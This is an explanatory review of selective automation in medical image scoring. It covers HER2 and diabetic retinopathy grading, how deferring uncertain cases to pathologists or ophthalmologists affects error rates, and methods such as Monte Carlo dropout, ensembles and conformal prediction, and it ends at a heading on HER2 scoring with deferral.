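# Deferring Uncertain Cases to Human Experts in Medical Image Scoring: The Case for Selective Automation and Its Limits

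## Scoring medical images, and ways to divide the work between software and experts

Medical image scoring means assigning a number, grade or category to an image of a patient's body or tissue, using a fixed scale. Pathologists score slices of tumour under a microscope, eye specialists grade photographs of the retina, and radiologists rate mammograms for signs of cancer. The score often determines whether a patient gets a particular drug, sees a specialist, or waits a year for the next check. Software can now produce many of these scores, and a hospital that adopts it has to decide how much of the work experts should still do.

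### Two scales

HER2 (human epidermal growth factor receptor 2) is a protein on the surface of cells that prompts them to grow. *Deep learning based automated HER2 score prediction using immunohistochemistry histopathological images* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 15–20% of breast cancers make too much of it or carry extra copies of its gene. These tumours tend to be aggressive, but drugs aimed at the protein have greatly improved survival. To identify these tumours, a laboratory treats a thin slice of tissue with an antibody that binds HER2 and leaves a coloured stain. A pathologist then judges how strongly and how completely the stain outlines each cell. *Fully automatic HER2 tissue segmentation for interpretable HER2 scoring* (2025) explains that each invasive tumour cell falls into one of four categories, and that the patient's score depends on how the cells are distributed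 among them. Non-invasive tumour cells can also take up the stain, so the pathologist has to exclude them.

*Reporting Template for Reporting Results of Biomarker Testing* (Allison and Krishnamurti, 2025) gives pathologists the exact criteria. A complete, intense outline around more than 10% of tumour cells scores 3+, which counts as HER2-positive. A complete outline of weak to moderate intensity around more than 10% of cells scores 2+, as do a few rarer patterns. A 2+ result is equivocal and generally leads to a further test that counts copies of the HER2 gene. Faint, incomplete staining in more than 10% of cells scores 1+. Tumours with no staining, or with faint, incomplete staining in 10% of cells or fewer, score 0.

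That last distinction mattered little before trastuzumab deruxtecan, a drug that trials found to help some patients whose tumours have only a little HER2. Patients whose cancer has spread may be eligible for it if they score 1+, or if they score 0 with some faint staining ("ultralow"), but not if there is no staining. Laboratories are still adapting. Those in Edmonton began to report the ultralow group in January 2026, according to Alberta Health Services' *Updated reporting of HER2 breast biomarker assay immunohistochemistry* (2026).

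The other example is diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina. It can destroy sight before the patient notices anything, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and grade the photographs on a five-point scale. The definitions and follow-up times below come from the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017) and are those for well-resourced health systems.

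| Grade | Main findings | Next examination | Refer to an ophthalmologist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities | 1–2 years | No |
| 2. Mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessels) only | 6–12 months | No |
| 3. Moderate | Microaneurysms and other signs, such as small haemorrhages | 3–6 months | Yes |
| 4. Severe | Many haemorrhages in every quadrant, or marked vessel changes | Under 3 months | Yes |
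| 5. Proliferative | New vessels growing, or bleeding in front of the retina | Under 1 month | Yes |

The numbering from 1 to 5 follows *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019). Many datasets number the grades from 0 to 4 instead (*Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, 2025), so grade 3 in one paper can be grade 2 in another. The referral threshold is more settled. The American Diabetes Association also recommends prompt referral for moderate or worse disease (*Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care*, 2026). Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, has its own scale because it can occur at any grade of retinopathy, and it can require referral by itself.

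### Where a one-grade error does harm

A cut-off is a point on a scale at which treatment or follow-up changes. Suppose a patient with no retinopathy (grade 1) is scored as grade 2. The patient returns some months early. In the International Council of Ophthalmology's schedule for poorer health systems, however, both grades have the same follow-up interval, so the mistake doesn't change when the patient returns.

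The same mistake is more serious between grades 2 and 3. A patient with grade 3 disease who is scored as grade 2 gets no referral, and may wait up to a year for an examination that should have happened within six months. The opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary appointment. A mistake between grades 3 and 4 matters less, because the patient sees an ophthalmologist either way and the ophthalmologist can correct the grade. However, the referral may be slower if proliferative disease (grade 4) is scored as severe (grade 3).

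A harmful error is a wrong score that leads to worse care, usually because the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. Studies often account for this when they count errors. Raghu and colleagues trained their software on all five grades but counted an error only when it confused referable and non-referable cases, so confusing grades 4 and 5 does not affect their error rate.

HER2 scoring leaves less room for error, because the next test or treatment changes at nearly every boundary between scores. A true 3+ read as 2+ will probably be corrected, since a gene test follows. But a true 2+ read as 1+ gets no gene test, so a patient whose tumour does have extra copies of the gene misses drugs that might have worked. In the study by Ma and colleagues, most of the software's errors were between neighbouring scores, but the harm from such errors depends on which scores were confused and in which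 direction. The study also included no slides with a score of 0, so it did not test the boundary between 0 and 1+, which trastuzumab deruxtecan has made important.

### What counts as the right answer

Judging whether a score is wrong requires a reference standard, which can be a laboratory test, the later course of the disease, or the judgement of experts. For scores read from images, it is very often a panel of experts. Ma and colleagues used the scores of two pathologists, who reviewed a slide together whenever they differed and agreed on a final score. In *Clinicopathological characteristics and response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy* (2026), two pathologists scored each slide without seeing each other's scores, and a third, more senior pathologist resolved disagreements by majority. For the retinal photographs in Raghu and colleagues' test set, several doctors discussed each image and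 agreed on one grade.

Software and individual experts are judged against other experts because the scales themselves depend on human perception. The line between a HER2 score of 0 and 1+ depends on staining that the criteria describe as "faint / barely perceptible", and no instrument defines what is perceptible to a pathologist. The gene test is more objective, but it shows whether the tumour has extra copies of the gene, and a slide can deserve a 2+ with or without them. Later disease is also a poor standard, because doctors treat the patients with high grades, and successful treatment hides what would have happened without it.

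So an "error" in most of this literature is a disagreement with a panel. Pathologists also disagree with each other, and some of the errors attributed to software will be close calls to which another panel might have given the same score as the software.

Once there is a reference standard, two rates describe performance on a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A false positive is a person whom the test flags wrongly, and a false negative is a person with the condition whom it clears. IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed onto the market for detecting diabetic retinopathy, has a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 87% for referable disease in the figures given by EyeWiki's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.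 Applied to an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have referable disease, those rates give roughly these numbers:

| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 97 | 117 (false positives) | 214 |
| Software clears the patient | 3 (false negatives) | 783 | 786 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flagged patients do not have the disease, even though both rates look high. This happens whenever healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones, as they do in screening.

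### Four ways to divide the work

In the oldest arrangement the expert works alone. The pathologist looks at the slide, decides on a score and signs the report.

Software can also propose a score for every case, with an expert checking each one before it goes out. This seems cautious because a human remains responsible for every result. But the expert time saved is only the difference between scoring a case and checking a proposed score, and safety depends on whether experts who see a proposed score notice when it is wrong.

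Under selective automation, the software's score is used without human review in some cases, and an expert scores the rest. Sending a case to the expert is called deferral. The software scores the image, and either it or a rule attached to it decides whether to defer the case. The expert may receive a deferred case with or without the software's score, and that choice could affect the expert's answer.

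Under full automation, the software releases every score. Raghu and colleagues treat this as one end of a range. The share of cases left to the software runs from zero, where the expert works alone, to 100%, which is full automation. Selective automation is everything in between. Having an expert check every score doesn't fit on this range, because the human and the software both work on the same case.

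Real systems can be hard to classify as full or selective automation. When the photographs are good enough, IDx-DR gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months. This fully automates the referral decision for every usable photograph, but if the task is to diagnose the eye, the software handles only the patients it clears, and a human examines the others. Some selection also happens before the software runs. EyeWiki notes limits on its use in pregnancy, when retinopathy can progress quickly, and in patients already diagnosed with serious eye disease.

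### Two rules for releasing a score

People use "selective automation" for two rules that can treat the same patient in opposite ways.

Deferral by uncertainty means releasing the software's scores when their uncertainty is low, wherever they fall on the scale, and sending the rest to an expert. Release of low-risk cases means releasing scores only for patients whom the software rates as very likely normal. Everyone else goes to an expert, including patients with obvious disease.

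Suppose the software gives each retinal photograph a probability, *m*, that it shows referable disease. The simplest measure of uncertainty that Raghu and colleagues tried is *m*(1 − *m*), which peaks at 0.25 when the probability is 50% and falls to about 0.02 when it is 2% or 98%. A rule that defers cases with high values of this measure releases the scores of the 2% and 98% patients and sends the 50% patient to an expert. A low-risk rule that releases only scores of 2% or less releases the 2% patient's score and sends the other two patients to an expert.

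The rules also leave different errors unreviewed. If the software releases only low-risk cases, the only error that can go unreviewed is missed disease, because an expert sees every other case. If the software defers only uncertain cases, it can still miss disease, and it can also release a confident false positive, such as a HER2 score of 3+ that puts a patient on a drug she does not need.

Screening suits the low-risk rule because most people screened are healthy and "normal" has a clear meaning. HER2 scoring has no comparably low-risk result, because every patient already has cancer and the lowest score can rule out a treatment. A trial in which software safely cleared normal images would therefore provide little evidence about releasing confident HER2 scores, even though both count as selective automation.

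### Coverage, selective risk and system error

Three numbers describe how a selective system performs. Coverage is the share of cases in which the software's score goes out without review. Selective risk is the error rate among those released scores only. System error is the error rate over all cases, and counts the software's mistakes on released cases together with the experts' mistakes on deferred ones:

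system error = (coverage × selective risk) + ((1 − coverage) × experts' error rate on deferred cases)

In this example, again with invented numbers, the software releases scores for 700 of 1,000 slides and leaves the other 300 to experts. The software gets 7 wrong and the experts get 24 wrong. Coverage is 70%, selective risk is 1%, the experts' error rate on their share is 8%, and the system error is 3.1% (31 in 1,000).

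Selective risk is the easiest of the three to make look good, because a developer can usually lower it by releasing scores for only the clearest cases. It therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it. It also leaves out what happens to the deferred patients, whose cases may well be the hard ones.

Some studies fill that gap with an assumption. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tested deferral on hospital records and chest X-rays. They reported accuracy separately for the patients the software kept and for all patients. For the overall figure, they assumed that every deferred patient received the correct diagnosis. This is convenient when a dataset has no expert readings, but it makes the overall figure a best case. In the invented example, the assumption would remove all 24 expert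 errors and lower the system error from 3.1% to 0.7%, with no change in anyone's care.

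## Why automating only some cases could reduce errors

Whether deferral reduces errors depends on how software and experts compare on particular groups of cases, which their overall error rates may not show. Selective automation differs from full automation only on the deferred cases, so it reduces errors if experts make fewer mistakes on those cases than the software would. It differs from expert-only scoring only on the released cases, so it reduces errors if the software makes fewer mistakes on those cases than experts would.

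In the invented example of 1,000 slides, the experts got 24 of the 300 deferred slides wrong. If the software would have got 60 of them wrong, deferral prevented 36 errors. If it would have got only 15 wrong, the hospital paid for 300 expert readings and deferral added nine errors.

### The argument in five premises

The case for selective automation rests on five claims, and each has a serious objection.

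1. The software's errors are concentrated in a minority of cases. In some tasks, however, the error-prone group may be most of the workload, and deferring it would leave little to automate.
2. A signal available before anyone knows the true answer picks those cases out. But software can be confidently wrong, and a warning method can meet its overall target while missing a whole type of error. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) found this in software that outlines lesions, where about a third of the errors far from the outline carried no warning.
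3. Experts do better than the software on those cases, in the conditions the arrangement creates. Yet what is hard for software is often hard for people. Pathologists in a survey of 1,452 laboratories agreed on whether a tumour scored 0 or 1+ in 70% of cases or fewer, according to Albuquerque, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status*.
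4. The errors left among the released scores are rare and mild enough to go unreviewed. The trouble is that nobody is in a position to catch them, and a low error rate on test images reveals little about how bad the worst error could be.
5. All this stays true as equipment, patients and staff change. *HER2-Low Breast Cancer*, a 2026 review, lists staining intensity, tissue fixation, antibodies and scanners among the things that can alter the performance of HER2 software. Experts may also lose skill if they stop seeing routine cases.

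If the first three premises hold, dividing cases between a model and human experts will beat full automation on a set of test images. The last two must also hold if a hospital wants to release the scores to patients.

### Splitting the cases as an allocation problem

The argument in this form goes back to the 2019 paper by Raghu and colleagues. They objected that researchers were comparing software with doctors by average accuracy, as if a hospital had to automate every case or none. Their alternative treats the decision as an optimisation problem with these ingredients:

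- *g(x)* is the software's error on case *x*.
- *f(x, k)* is the human error on case *x* after *k* units of effort. A unit could be one doctor's reading or a fixed amount of time.
- *B* is the total human effort available.

The hospital divides its cases into a group *S* for the software and a group *T* for humans, and decides how much effort *kₓ* each case in *T* receives. It tries to

minimise: (sum of *g(x)* over *S*) + (sum of *f(x, kₓ)* over *T*)

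while keeping the total effort within *B*.

Full automation puts every case in *S*, and relying on experts alone puts every case in *T*. Both are possible splits, so the best split can never do worse than either. But evidence is needed to show whether a hospital can find a good split, because it has to estimate *f* and *g* for each new image without knowing the correct answer.

Raghu and colleagues simplified the problem by giving every case in *T* the same effort. Suppose the budget allows *c* readings per case on average, and the software takes a share *α* of the cases. Each remaining case then gets *c*/(1 − *α*) readings, so automating half the cases doubles the attention available for the others. The triage score of a case is the human error at that level of effort minus the software's error:

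triage score = *f*(*x*, *c*/(1 − *α*)) − *g*(*x*)

Raghu and colleagues ranked the cases by score, gave the highest-scoring ones to the software, and tried different values of *α* to see which produced the fewest errors.

The triage score differs from a plain measure of uncertainty because it also accounts for the human expert's chance of error. Suppose the software and the pathologist each have a 40% chance of misreading a slide. A rule based on the software's uncertainty would defer that slide. Its triage score is zero because the pathologist would do no better, and might prevent more errors by reading a different slide. Later deferral rules, including Google DeepMind's CoDoC, build on the same comparison between software and expert.

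### Two sources of gain in ten cases

Dividing cases between a model and human experts can reduce errors by sending each case to whichever handles it better, and by letting the experts put the effort they save into the hard cases. A hypothetical example shows the two effects separately.

Suppose a clinic has ten retinal photographs and its doctors can do ten readings in total. Eight photographs are ordinary. The software misreads 1% of ordinary photographs, and a single doctor misreads 10%, mostly through slips. The other two are unusual, perhaps because dust on the lens looks like a lesion. The software misreads 40% of unusual photographs, and a single doctor misreads 20%. The table gives the expected errors over 100 such batches, or 1,000 photographs.

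| Arrangement | Doctor readings per batch | Errors on ordinary images | Errors on unusual images | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor reads each image | 10 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Software scores every image | 0 | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Software scores the ordinary images, one doctor reads each unusual one | 2 | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Software scores the ordinary images, five doctors vote on each unusual one | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

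The software makes fewer errors than the doctors overall, but more on unusual photographs. With one reading per image, the triage score (the doctor's error rate minus the software's) is 0.09 for an ordinary photograph (0.10 − 0.01) and −0.20 for an unusual one (0.20 − 0.40). Sending only the unusual ones to a doctor cuts the total from 88 errors under full automation to 48. This gain comes from better assignment and uses two of every ten available readings. Using the other eight on the same two photographs cuts the total to 20, a further gain that comes from reallocating effort.

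The second gain is less certain because the last row assumes that the five doctors make mistakes independently. If they all misread the same photographs, for example because of dust spots, the extra readings prevent no errors and the total stays at 48. Voting also helps only if each doctor is right more often than wrong. If each had a 60% chance of misreading an unusual photograph, a majority of five would be wrong 68% of the time.

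### What happened with retinal photographs

To test the idea, Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network on retinal photographs that typically had one to three doctors' grades each. Each photograph in the smaller test set had many individual grades, plus an agreed grade that served as the reference standard. They set the network's threshold so that it referred as many patients as the doctors' majority vote did, so neither could look better just by referring more patients.

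They then trained two small networks to estimate the parts of the triage score. One predicted whether the software's answer would differ from the doctors' grades, and the other predicted whether the doctors would disagree with each other. The second network built on *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, in which the same group (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) found that doctors disagreed about referral on more than 20% of images, and that a network could partly predict disagreement from the photograph alone. Given one image with high disagreement and one with low, their best model ranked the pair correctly about 78% of the time. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, though, because doctors can all agree on the wrong grade.

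| Arrangement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | about 5.5% |
| Full automation | about 4% |
| Best split | about 3.5% |

The split removed roughly one in eight of the errors that remained under full automation. Ranking the images by the software's uncertainty alone, *m*(1 − *m*), also beat both extremes, but by less. Ranking them by the true difference between human and software error did much better still. Raghu and colleagues concluded from this that better triage might bring more benefit than further small improvements in diagnostic accuracy. However, no working system could apply this last ranking because it uses the reference answers, so its result is an upper limit.

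The improvement from 4% to 3.5% may represent very few patients. Raghu and colleagues do not state the size of their test set, but they cite Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) for its agreed grades. That paper, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, used a validation set of 1,813 gradable photographs, 210 of them with referable disease. If the two sets are the same, the improvement amounts to about nine photographs. The 3.5% is also the best result from the values of *α* that the researchers tried on the test images. A hospital would have to choose *α* in advance and would probably do a little worse.

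The evidence that errors cluster is stronger. The researchers estimated that doctors were more reliable than the software on only about 5% of the images. The software made no errors on a group that contained 35% of the images when the researchers ranked them by its uncertainty, and 44% when they used the two extra networks.

The size of that error-free group is unstable because the group ends at the first mistake in the ranking. Raghu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second dataset with noisier grades, where the overall error rate was about 10%. With the extra networks, the error-free share there was only 10%. It would have been 24% without two errors that one of three training runs placed early in its ranking.

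HER2 errors also cluster, but less conveniently, at the 1+ score. Albuquerque and colleagues pooled 13 studies and found that software recognised 97% of 3+ scores, 89% of 2+ scores and 69% of 1+ scores, with pathologists' scores as the reference. Many of these studies counted small patches of a slide rather than whole patients, so the exact figures may not carry over to a laboratory. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Algorithm for Accurate Estrogen Receptor (ER)*, a 2026 study of software for hormone receptors, reports a similar pattern. The software missed 7 tumours positive for the oestrogen receptor and 18 positive for the progesterone receptor, and most of these had low positive scores.

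When the software misread a 1+ tumour, it usually scored it 0. To catch most of these errors, a laboratory would have to defer many of the slides scored 0, as well as those scored 1+. Albuquerque and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 60% of metastatic HER2-negative breast cancers have low levels of HER2. Hard cases may therefore be the majority among these patients, which is the objection to the first premise.

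### Whether extra effort helps, and whether it arrives

Retinal grading gives some support to the idea that using more readers reduces errors. In the study by Krause and colleagues, three ophthalmologists each caught about 75% of the referable cases, and their majority vote caught 84%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have missed about 15% of these cases. It missed 16%, so the independence assumption was nearly right for this group. Three retina specialists caught 88% of the referable cases by majority vote and found the remaining 12% only by discussing their disagreements.

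Focusing the extra readings on hard cases can also be efficient. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes an algorithm that asks more experts about cases that are harder to label. The algorithm reached similar accuracy with far fewer expert readings than methods that assign the same number of experts to every case.

I expect extra readers to help less at the bottom of the HER2 scale. *HER2‐Ultralow*, a 2026 study of tumours initially scored 0, compared two pathologists with breast cancer expertise and then added a third. Agreement generally rose, but remained only fair for the ultralow and 1+ categories.

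A hospital may not reallocate the freed effort at all. It could cut the readings and keep the money, and the fourth row of the invented table would then never happen. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, write that it "remains undocumented" whether AI triage tools shift radiologists' attention towards complex work. (Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment.)

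How the work is divided between software and radiologists can matter a great deal for patients. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* simulated several ways of using AI in breast screening and measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year in full health). In the main version, two radiologists read each image with a risk score of 8 to 10. Another version left all the lower scores to the software and had one radiologist, instead of two, read the riskier images. This version saved the most on screening, but the health gain fell from 10.8 quality-adjusted life years to 5.2.

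Cost can also favour full automation, which appears to conflict with Raghu and colleagues. *When Machines Will Take Over?*, by Ahsen, Ayvaci and Mookerjee, models a hospital that pays for each expert reading, each follow-up and each missed cancer. Under some cost conditions, the best choice moves from experts alone to shared work to full automation as the algorithm improves. The two analyses disagree mostly because they treat the cost of an expert reading differently. Raghu and colleagues treat the human budget as already paid for, so there is never a reason to leave readings unused. Ahsen and colleagues count the cost of each reading, and once the algorithm is good enough, the errors a reading prevents no longer justify that cost.

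The model also assumes that, among patients with the same true health status, the radiologist's decision doesn't depend on the software's risk score. Cancers that the software scores as uncertain are then no harder for the radiologist than other cancers. The model therefore leaves out much of the difficulty with the third premise.

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (2026), a UK modelling study, also found the highest net monetary benefit when AI replaced both human readers of a mammogram, because this saved £160 per woman. But the health gain was about half as large as with one human reader plus AI.

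### When a software error counts for more

A hospital may regard an error by software as worse than the same error by a doctor. Such errors may be harder to notice and correct, or patients may simply prefer a human decision. Raghu and colleagues represent this with a weight, λ, on the software's errors:

minimise: λ × (sum of *g(x)* over *S*) + (sum of *f(x, kₓ)* over *T*)

If λ is 5, one software error counts as much as five human errors. In the ten-case example, full automation then scores 440 (88 × 5), worse than the 120 for doctors alone. The split with five readers scores 52 (8 × 5 + 12), because only 8 of its 20 errors come from the software. It stays ahead of doctors alone until λ reaches about 13.5. Distrust of software that is strong enough to rule out full automation may therefore not justify rejecting a split.

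If the software makes no errors in a group of cases, its error rate multiplied by λ is still zero, so it should handle that group however much the hospital distrusts it. This is why Raghu and colleagues looked for error-free groups. But finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. If a group of about 800 images (44% of 1,813) contained no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 4 in 1,000 by the usual 95% bound. With λ at 20, that would count as 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 5.5%.

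The weight depends on who made the error, not on how it affected the patient. The retinal error rates also count a missed referral and an unnecessary one equally, although the group's 2018 paper describes failure to refer as the most serious mistake. The error rate could therefore in principle fall from 4% to 3.5% while more disease is missed. A hospital that cares about harmful errors would have to give missed disease its own, higher weight in both *f* and *g*.

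### What the study assumed about the doctors

Raghu and colleagues simulated deferral in the 2019 study by drawing at random from grades that doctors had already given the photographs, so no doctor worked with a deferral system. When the simulation sent a photograph to three doctors, it picked three existing grades and took the majority.

This design let the researchers compare many different splits on the same images without guessing how doctors would respond to the software's answer. In a further analysis, they combined the software's answer with the doctors' grades, and a mixture of human and software work still did best. An experiment with radiologists also gives some reason to keep the two separate. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar concluded from it that, unless people can learn to avoid certain mistakes in using AI, the best design assigns cases either to a human or to AI, and rarely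 to a human with AI assistance.

However, the simulated *f(x, k)* describes doctors grading images that software had not selected for them. In a working system, they would mostly see images that were difficult for the software, and they would probably know it. They might look more carefully, tire sooner, or start to expect disease in every photograph. Any of these would change the human error rate on the deferred cases, where it must be low for selective automation to reduce errors, and grades collected beforehand cannot show by how much.

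## Finding the scores most likely to be wrong: methods and results in pathology

The second premise of the case for selective automation is that some signal can identify the scores likely to be wrong before anyone knows the true answer. An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to do this. It only has to rank the cases so that the wrong scores are concentrated at one end of the ranking, and doesn't have to supply the correct score.

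Pathology researchers have mostly estimated how uncertain a score is from the network's output, repeated runs on the same image, disagreement among several networks, or comparison with earlier cases.

### The network's own confidence

A network that scores HER2 gives each possible score a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A slide might get 0.03 for a score of 0, 0.62 for 1+, 0.33 for 2+ and 0.02 for 3+. The software then reports 1+, with a confidence of 0.62. If the laboratory's threshold is 0.8, the slide goes to a pathologist. The measure *m*(1 − *m*) in the retinal study by Raghu and colleagues applies the same idea to a yes-or-no question. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) uses thresholds on a model's raw output to decide which prostate slides get an extra stain.

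This takes no extra computation, but a confidence of 0.62 often doesn't mean a 62% chance of being right. In a well-calibrated network, scores given with a confidence of 0.62 are right about 62% of the time. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* that deep learning models are often overconfident. Training pushes a network's confidence in the labelled score towards 1, and can keep doing so after accuracy has stopped improving.

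A deferral rule can still work when a model is overconfident. If every confidence is too high but the model ranks the cases correctly, a laboratory can use the error rate at each confidence level to choose a threshold. The rule misses errors when wrong scores are among the most confident, because no threshold can then separate them from the correct scores.

### Running the same image many times

Monte Carlo dropout tests how steady a network's score is. Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. They normally stop using dropout after training, but in this method they leave it on, run the same image many times with different units off each time, and compare the scores. A slide that gets 3+ in every run is safer to release without expert review than one that moves between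 1+ and 2+.

*Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (Ianni, Soans and colleagues, 2019) reports an early large test of software, developed at the company Proscia, that sorts skin specimens into four broad groups. The software runs each slide 30 times, averages the output for each group, and takes the highest average as its confidence. The researchers set three confidence thresholds on slides from one laboratory, aiming for accuracies of 90%, 95% and 98%. They then adjusted the software with about 520 slides from each of three other laboratories and applied the same thresholds to 13,537 images from those laboratories.

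| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among released specimens | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 22% |
| Aimed at 90% | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| Aimed at 95% | 46% | 94% | 6% |
| Aimed at 98% | 20% | 98% | 2% |

These are four points on a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. To draw the whole curve, a researcher ranks the cases from most to least certain, releases them one by one, and records the error rate among those released so far. If the uncertainty estimate is useless, the curve is roughly flat, because the released cases are a random sample. If it is perfect, the risk stays at zero until all the correct scores have been released.

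The table can also be used to estimate how many errors each further cut in coverage catches. Out of every 100 specimens, the loosest threshold withholds 17, and the software was wrong on about 8 of them. The middle threshold withholds another 37, including about 11 errors. The strictest withholds 26 more, including only 2 or 3 errors.

The software was therefore right on about 91% of the specimens that only the strictest threshold withheld. Experts would have to do better than that for the extra deferral to reduce errors. Ianni and colleagues put agreement between pathologists on skin specimens at 90–95%, so moving from 94% to 98% accuracy among released specimens may prevent few errors or none, and would certainly require many more expert readings. The risk–coverage curve doesn't show whether deferral reduces errors overall, because it contains no information about the experts.

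Such a curve can also make a method look better than it is if researchers choose the threshold after seeing the test results. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier studies for this in *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, and set their own thresholds on training data alone. Their networks distinguished two common types of lung cancer, using Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty. In one outside dataset, accuracy was 85.3% for a standard network on all patients and 97.5% for the high-confidence patients. In another, from the Mayo Clinic, the figures were 94.1% and 100%.

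The team also tested whether the method gives low confidence to ambiguous images. They used a second network to generate artificial images halfway between the two cancers, and mixed these into the training and validation data under random labels. At most 0.8% of the artificial slides got a high-confidence answer, compared with 71–93% of the real ones. This is good evidence that Monte Carlo dropout can detect a case near the line between two categories.

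### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, for example from different random starting points or on different portions of the data. Their answers for a slide tend to be similar when the training data leave little doubt about it and to vary when the data allow several answers, so the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate.

*Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (Xu, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 networks to score PD-L1, a protein that can help a tumour escape the immune system. In lung cancer, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells whose membranes stain for the protein. The result, with cut-offs at 1% and 50%, helps determine who gets the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab. Each network estimated this percentage, and the uncertainty was the standard deviation of the 15 estimates.

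They tested this on 114 slides from one English hospital, none of which had been used to train the networks, with the average of three pathologists' scores as the reference standard. The software was off by an average of 0.6 percentage points in the most certain quarter of the slides and 16.4 in the least certain quarter. The two most uncertain slides were among three on which a pathologist later corrected their own score, so the spread may also help find human mistakes.

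That strongly supports the premise if "wrong" means "far from the correct percentage", but gives much weaker support if it means "on the wrong side of a cut-off".

### Stating the tolerable error rate in advance

With conformal prediction, the user first decides how often the software may be wrong. The software then returns a set of possible scores for each case instead of a single one. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied it to prostate biopsies. The basic procedure has four steps:

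1. Set aside some biopsies with known answers that the network did not train on. Olsson and colleagues used 837 for this calibration set.
2. For each one, compute how poorly the network's output fits the true label. A common choice is one minus the output for that label.
3. For a new biopsy, try each label in turn. Find the share of calibration biopsies with that label that fit even worse.
4. Keep the label if this share is above the tolerated error rate, and drop it otherwise.

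Suppose the tolerated error rate is 5%. If 30% of the known cancers fit "cancer" worse than the new biopsy does, "cancer" stays in the set. If only 1% of the known benign biopsies fit "benign" worse, "benign" drops out. That leaves one label, which the software can release. The case goes to a pathologist if both labels stay, because the software cannot rule out either one at this error rate, or if neither stays, because the biopsy is unlike anything in the calibration set.

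In telling cancer from benign tissue, the software alone made 14 errors in 794 biopsies. With conformal prediction at a confidence level of 99.9%, it made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%). If the remaining error was one of the original 14, the flagged group contained 13 wrong answers and 162 right ones. Pathologists would then reduce total errors if they misread fewer than 13 of the 175, or about 7%. Olsson and colleagues cite a general error rate of 2% for pathologists, although it could be higher on the flagged biopsies.

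The calibration set was too small, however, to guarantee 99.9%. It contained 366 cancers, and with the usual formula the lowest error rate that 366 examples can guarantee is 1 in 367. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 examples of each label. The observed rate of one error in 794 is therefore encouraging but not guaranteed.

Grading the cancers was much harder. Prostate cancers fall into five grade groups based on the Gleason system, which describes how abnormal the glands look. The software alone disagreed with an experienced pathologist on 117 of 354 cancers (33%). At a confidence level of 80%, it gave only wrong grades in 62 cases. It gave several grades, including the correct one, in another 153 cases, no grade in seven, and the correct grade alone in only 132 (37%). If most of the 62 cases got a single wrong grade, nearly a third of the grades the software could release would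 be wrong, almost the same share as without deferral.

This can happen without breaking the guarantee, which covers all the sets together, not the single-label sets alone. Suppose a laboratory tolerates 5% errors in 1,000 cases, so 50 sets may lack the true label. If 500 cases get a single label and all 50 failures are among them, the selective risk is 10%. The guarantee still holds, but the released scores are wrong twice as often as a reader of "95% confidence" might expect. The risk also depends on the mix of cases. The method flagged 80% of 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns, but 3 of the 36 answers it could still release were wrong.

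Prediction sets can also be poor guides to what the experts are unsure about. Hagos and colleagues tested three conformal methods on cervical smear images, each labelled by four experts. With a target of 95%, the sets contained the majority label for 89–98% of the images, but they matched the experts' exact group of labels only about a third of the time. This mismatch matters if a pathologist sees the set and takes each label in it as a serious possibility, but not if the software just defers every case with more than one label.

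*Morphology Predicts Grade, Transcriptomics Predicts Nodal Status*, published in September 2026, also attaches conformal sets to a prostate grading model and evaluates them by how often they contain the true grade and how large they are. A hospital would also need to know how many single-grade sets are wrong and how well pathologists grade the other cases.

### HER2 scoring with deferral

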